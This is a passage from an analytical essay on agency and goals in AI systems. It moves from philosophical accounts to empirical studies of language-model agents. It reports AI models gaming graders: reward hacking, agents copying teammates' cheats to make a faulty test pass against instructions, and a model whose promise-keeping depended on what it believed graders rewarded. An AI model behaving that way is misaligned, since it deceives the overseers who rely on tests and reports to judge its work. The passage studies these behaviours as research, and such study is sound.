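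Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and the same run fits all of these goals. Changing the cheese can distinguish them, but only if the observer has thought of the alternatives. They also consider two mice competing for one piece, where each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness can't be objective, because it only measures how well a formal model fits a system.

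In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues separated goals from ability by measuring what a system can do in controlled tests and then comparing its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. Under this method, a cup robot that drops half the cups because its gripper is weak would not be judged less goal-directed for that reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also judges behaviour against what the agent believes. A robot that drives into a wall where its map shows a door may still be pursuing its goal well. The paper notes that experiments can in principle identify a goal from behaviour alone if the agent is a perfect optimizer, keeps the same goal in every new environment and hides nothing from the experimenter, but that language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

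The adaptation test is also still in use. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on it and sets aside whether the system has any experiences.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize a point that Kenton and colleagues had made about their choice of variables. They list four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior commitment that the system itself doesn't determine. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless some principle excludes such goals. They call the set of commitments a *reference frame*.

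*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, and proposes looking for a particular class of information processing inside the system. But agency can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and once we have chosen one, the speed is a matter of fact. The comparison only partly supports Abel and colleagues, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames. They admit that they have neither a mathematical definition of an agent's frame nor an established principle for choosing one, although they suggest that Dennett's standard of predictive usefulness might provide such a principle.

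### Agency as something people grant

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give one another in social interaction, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. On their view, all these tests are misdirected, because agency is not a quantity inside a model that could increase with the next version. They cite an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to treat it as an agent and others did not.

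They analyse agency along two dimensions. *Flexibility* means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, that one may be entitled to act, and that one may have obligations. They applied this grid to six influential definitions of agents from the 1990s, with these results:

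- All six included control and composition.
- Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation and obligation.
- None included praise and blame or entitlement.
- Five treated agency purely as a property of an individual, and Castelfranchi's did so in part.

They found recent papers on language models that treat agency as a useful product feature that comes in degrees. They also criticize deception experiments in which researchers tell a model that it *wants* to achieve something. In their view, these researchers already treat the model as an agent before looking for evidence of scheming. They worry that this way of talking will help companies shift blame onto their products.

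Timaite and Castelle picked a few well-cited definitions as typical examples, so their reading can't show how common each view is. They also argue that the older definitions are incoherent if accountability is fundamental to agency, but the engineers who wrote those definitions never accepted that premise. The engineers wanted to build machines that work without supervision, and a machine can do that whether or not anyone holds it accountable.

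Their account is more convincing about responsibility. If the cup robot scalds a visitor, we can't determine whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer is responsible by measuring how goal-directed the robot is. A court could decide that, but its decision wouldn't help us predict whether the robot will push past the next visitor in its way.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects divisions in the world itself, as gold does, instead of our interests. In 2026 a critic within the AI safety discussion argued that agency is not a natural kind, comparing it with the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that facts about whether someone is the same person over time consist only of facts about memory, character and so on, and that the word "same" is a useful summary that breaks down in unusual cases. On the critic's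 view, agency similarly summarizes facts about how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and processes information.

On this argument, people go wrong when they take the summary for a deeper fact. They then assume that *real* agents maximize utility, and that humans and existing AI systems are imperfect versions that will develop towards this. The critic rejected the usual argument for this view, because agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps. The critic also had a practical worry about describing AI systems as single-minded maximizers. Talking about uranium as if it wanted to explode may make people more careful and has no effect on the uranium, but descriptions of AI systems can end up in the data that shapes later systems.

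One objector asked what standard agency was failing to meet. If a natural kind is just a category that is useful in science, as W. V. Quine thought, then agency, the objector argued, qualifies as much as many concepts in biology do. The same objector pointed out that the attack on utility theory concerns rationality and does not apply to wider notions of agency, including theories that drop the independence axiom or treat agents as coalitions. Another reader argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any creature that moves, senses and handles things. A third observed that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals, whether or not agency is a natural kind.

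The critic conceded that the focus on utility theory may have been misplaced, but maintained that many people assume agents will inevitably try to become rational. The reply is fair, but it narrows the conclusion, because one can reject that assumption and still think that agency is a natural kind.

The dispute has practical consequences because knowing that something belongs to a natural kind lets us predict its other properties. If we know that a lump is gold, we can predict the temperature at which it will melt. If agency were a natural kind, seeing a system complete long tasks would give us reason to expect it to protect itself and have consistent preferences too. So far, it has been easy to find systems with some traits associated with agency but not others. Leela looks ahead in chess but sometimes does not use the result, and a thermostat regulates a room's temperature but cannot adapt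 if the heater is rewired. Inferring one trait from another therefore requires evidence that the two occur together in that kind of system.

### The goal that arguments about AI risk need

In 2021 Rohin Shah raised a problem for anyone who accepts Dennett's account and also fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. He was discussing *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay that explains agency in Dennett's terms. People who argue that AI is dangerous predict that a system will do something new and disastrous once deployed, usually on the grounds that it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that we can predict the system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, we have checked such predictions only in situations where nothing disastrous happened. Shah asked why they should still hold in a situation where the prediction is human extinction. He thought the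 argument needed something more, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends in the evidence or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that we can require the intentional description to work in new situations too. To find a description that does, we would have to follow the actual causes of the behaviour closely, which takes further assumptions about how the system works. These would add to Dennett's account without replacing it as an explanation of what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed with all of this.

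The additional evidence has to distinguish between goals that fit the observed behaviour equally well. Suppose the cup robot follows a blue line to the desk every day. "It wants the cup on the desk" and "it wants to stay on the line" predict this behaviour equally well, so a measure based on those days can't tell them apart. If somebody repaints the line so that it leads to the stairs, the first description predicts that the robot will leave the line to reach the desk, and the second predicts that it will follow the line and fall down the stairs.

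The argument for risk therefore needs a goal to be a lasting causal disposition. The system must adjust its behavior as needed to keep producing a certain result, even in situations it never met in training and when people try to stop it. We must also have grounds for identifying that result before the new situation arises. The disposition need not be a sentence in memory, as Fodor's view would suggest it is, or a utility function over everything. It could depend partly on the system's surroundings, as long as they will still be there in the situations the argument concerns.

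Of the three formal tests, the adaptation test comes closest, if we apply it to the deployed system alone. A policy that nobody is retraining can still pass if it has a memory and can learn during a task. If the cup robot's steering is reversed and it corrects itself after two wrong turns, it has adapted without any change to its program. Passing once doesn't show how far the disposition extends. To predict what the robot would do about a person reaching for its off switch, researchers would also need to know whether it can recognize that the person is about to stop the delivery, and whether anything else it has learned would keep it from interfering.

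## Goals, preferences and plans in language-model agents

Language-model agents are good subjects for testing whether an agent has lasting dispositions, because researchers can run the same agent thousands of times and change one sentence in the description of its situation each time. Since 2025, researchers have done this to find out what these agents prefer and pursue, and how much other agents influence them.

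### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Developers first train it on a large collection of writing. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader* (a program, another model or a person) scores its attempts at tasks.

A programmer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a text called its *context*, which holds its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. It writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The agents in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) could list, read and write files, run some tests, and submit their work with a note, using up to 20 tool calls.

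Many agents also write themselves a plan, often a to-do list, and revise it as they go. The model reads the plan along with everything else in its context and writes the next action. Usually no separate program executes the plan, whereas one did for the robot Shakey.

The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns during a task has to be in the context or in files. The model and its software follow a policy whose input is a history, and other people or agents can edit parts of that history. It is hard to say on which side of the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment an agent's to-do list belongs, because the list works as the agent's memory but is also a file that others can change.

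### Utility functions fitted to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a utility function could describe language models' choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". Because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

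They then treated the utility of each outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), following a normal distribution. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should pick *x* about 76% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and the researchers check the result on choices they held back.

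Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, and the value they placed on a gamble came closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

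The method can detect cycles, but it is much worse at testing completeness, the axiom that Thornley criticized. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. If it always picks the first option, pooling the two orders gives each option 50%, which the fitted function treats as near-indifference.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two answer scales. The model favored lives in some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. In other tests, reversing the order of the answers or changing their format often shifted a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

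Training may have taught GPT-4o to decline such rankings, so its neutral answers don't prove that it values all lives equally. The answers are also compatible with both indifference and a gap in its preferences. Offering eleven lives in one country against ten in another could help distinguish the two. A model that was indifferent at ten against ten should choose the eleven, while one with a gap might still decline to choose.

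Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, improving a single feature at every step. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times apiece. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard, although the models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when shown them side by side.

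The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than both the smallest and the largest. Without written reasoning, the smallest model met the standard in 25.3% of sequences, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. With reasoning, the figures were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

Under this standard, one small dip fails a whole sequence, and most sequences came close to rising throughout. But a sequence that never changes passes, and the average curve of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score, was nearly flat. So the 59.5% figure does not measure the share of a model's values that are coherent.

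 It does mean that a utility function can predict most of a model's choices while hiding many local reversals.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. For seven models, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, the researchers promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models compared the entries in pairs without seeing the promise.

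Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8%. Promised outcomes did have some effect, because when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5% against work with no promised outcome. That may reflect training against helping with harm more than a general ranking of outcomes. Either way, a utility function that predicts a model's choices between A and B can be a very poor predictor of how hard the model will work for A.

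In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes a more systematic test for coherence, using theorems that state exactly when a finite set of choices fits some utility function. Suppose an assistant has $6 to spend on drinks. When tea costs $2 and coffee $1, it buys three teas, and when the prices are reversed, it buys three coffees. Each time, the other purchase would have cost only $3. If more of either drink is always better, no utility function fits both choices. One standard index is 1 for choices without such waste and 0.5 for this pair.

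Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on this index in an earlier study, which used only two goods and few budgets. Other researchers have built working money pumps against language models. Andrews runs no new experiments and stresses that a model could pass every test while pursuing a terrible objective. He also advises testing a model within one fixed role, since it isn't clear that choices made in different roles should agree. A utility function may then describe a model in a particular role, so the same model may have one function as a grocery shopper and another as an investor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly treats such tests as diagnostics, because their results vary with the prompt, the model and the subject.

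### Reward, instruction and tendency

The "goal" of a language-model agent can mean the reward its developers used in training, the instruction in its context or the result its behaviour tends to bring about. These can differ. In one test, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked a model still in training for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in its context described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

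*Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* makes a related distinction between the states an agent aims for and the metric that shaped it. Only the first still operates after training stops. People keep learning while they act, so both operate in them at once.

Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not become a trained system's goal. If somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the action. Training does select for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, so this selection doesn't show that reward is the system's goal. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive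 success as such.

Turner limited this argument to certain learning methods and accepted that AIXI would maximize reward, since reward is part of its formula. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that many other reinforcement-learning algorithms would do so too. The objection holds for programs that calculate expected reward while choosing an action. A difficulty that Turner acknowledged in 2025 is more serious for language models. A model trained on text about rewards and graders can already reason about them when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen that reasoning after all.

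Models often exploit flaws in how graders check their work, a behaviour called *reward hacking*. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that in most of these cases models are exploiting a badly specified task, which differs from choosing an action because it brings reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise distinguishes a learned habit, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, from a motive to score well.

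Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment that can tell these apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy writes compact loops than the second. If the first did so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

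Measurements at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training showed that the grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Beliefs about the grader also came to affect honesty. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool depended much more on which behaviour it believed graders rewarded.

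This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model tend to pursue what a grader rewards, as Turner's critics feared. It doesn't show that training must do this, and the study leaves open whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### What a written plan does

If a written plan worked like a STRIPS plan, the agent would carry out its steps in order unless one failed. If the plan is instead a resource in Suchman's sense, the agent will consult it but choose each action based on the whole situation.

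Removing plans lowers performance, as both accounts predict. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested agents in a text-based game of household tasks. Agents that wrote down thoughts between actions, including subgoals, completed 71% of the tasks in their best run, while agents that only acted completed 45%. In one failing run, a person edited two of the thoughts and the agent then changed course and succeeded, so the text affected what the agent did.

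How much written reasoning affects a model's answer varies. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short models' written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks this often changed the final answer, while on others the model usually gave the same answer. The study used questions rather than long tasks, and the models are old. The results fit the view of written reasoning as a resource better than the view of it as a program. They also allow a third possibility, that the model had settled its answer before writing and the text had no effect on it. This is plausible because models can select a later word in advance.

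In Vaid's experiments, some agents saw a teammate cheat successfully on one programming problem and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with no cheating in view. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheating. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes evidently carried over much less of the tendency to cheat than the full conversation did. However, they were not plans, and an agent might not record that it had cheated.

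Researchers could base a sharper test on Agre's complaint that a program monitoring its plan detects when a step fails but not when a better route opens. They could let an agent write a plan, then make a shortcut available while leaving every planned step possible. An agent that treats the plan as a resource could take the shortcut, whereas one that merely executes the plan would ignore it.

### Agents that see others cheat

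Vaid mainly asked whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna.

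When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing what its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example, a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

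The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

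The 44% and 2% don't by themselves measure a neighbour's influence, because conditions that favour cheating produce both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours. The team experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect, since Vaid controlled what the file contained. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid considers two explanations, that the label acts as permission and that the record supplies a working method. Both probably contribute. The audit line changed the label but not the method, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated, which suggests that the example matters too.

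### Whether errors become more consistent

An agent pursuing the wrong goal should repeatedly fail in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides models' errors into *bias*, the consistent part, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts. It measures incoherence as the share of total error due to variance.

For coding tasks, the error measure was based on which tests an agent's program passed. If the program passes a certain test in 90% of attempts, the average squared error is 0.1, of which bias accounts for (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and variance for 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, here 90%. For a test passed in only 10% of attempts, it is 10%. A very reliable agent whose rare failures are unpredictable can therefore have high incoherence.

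The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. When Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were less consistent, although about as accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

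As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements don't fully support this, because varied answers don't imply a varying goal. A student who wants to pass but doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time. The researchers also note that their tasks had no serious flaw in the training objective. Where the objective is badly specified, they expect that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

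### Stable goals and changing surroundings

The best evidence for stable dispositions is that different models behave differently in the same surroundings. When the models could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while most of the other models tested cheated far more than they did alone. The record was the same for each model, so the difference must come from the models. How far this difference extends is uncertain, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The growing grader gap also supports a stable tendency, since the target stays fixed while the behaviour that serves it changes.

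The situated picture better fits the behavior of gpt-5.6-luna, whose cheating rate rose from 7% to 94% with no change to its weights or to the rule against cheating. It is also consistent with the finding that fitted utilities fail to act as incentives. Anyone who tested this model on its own and inferred a lasting commitment to the rule would have predicted its behavior in a team badly.

If a grader accepts one agent's cheat, we would expect its teammates to copy it whether they have a stable goal of satisfying the grader or imitate each other. In the first case, they learn from the record what the grader accepts. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could show an agent the accepted cheat but convincingly tell it that hidden tests will check its own submission. The agent should then write honest code if its goal is to satisfy the grader, but still copy the cheat if it is imitating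 its teammates.
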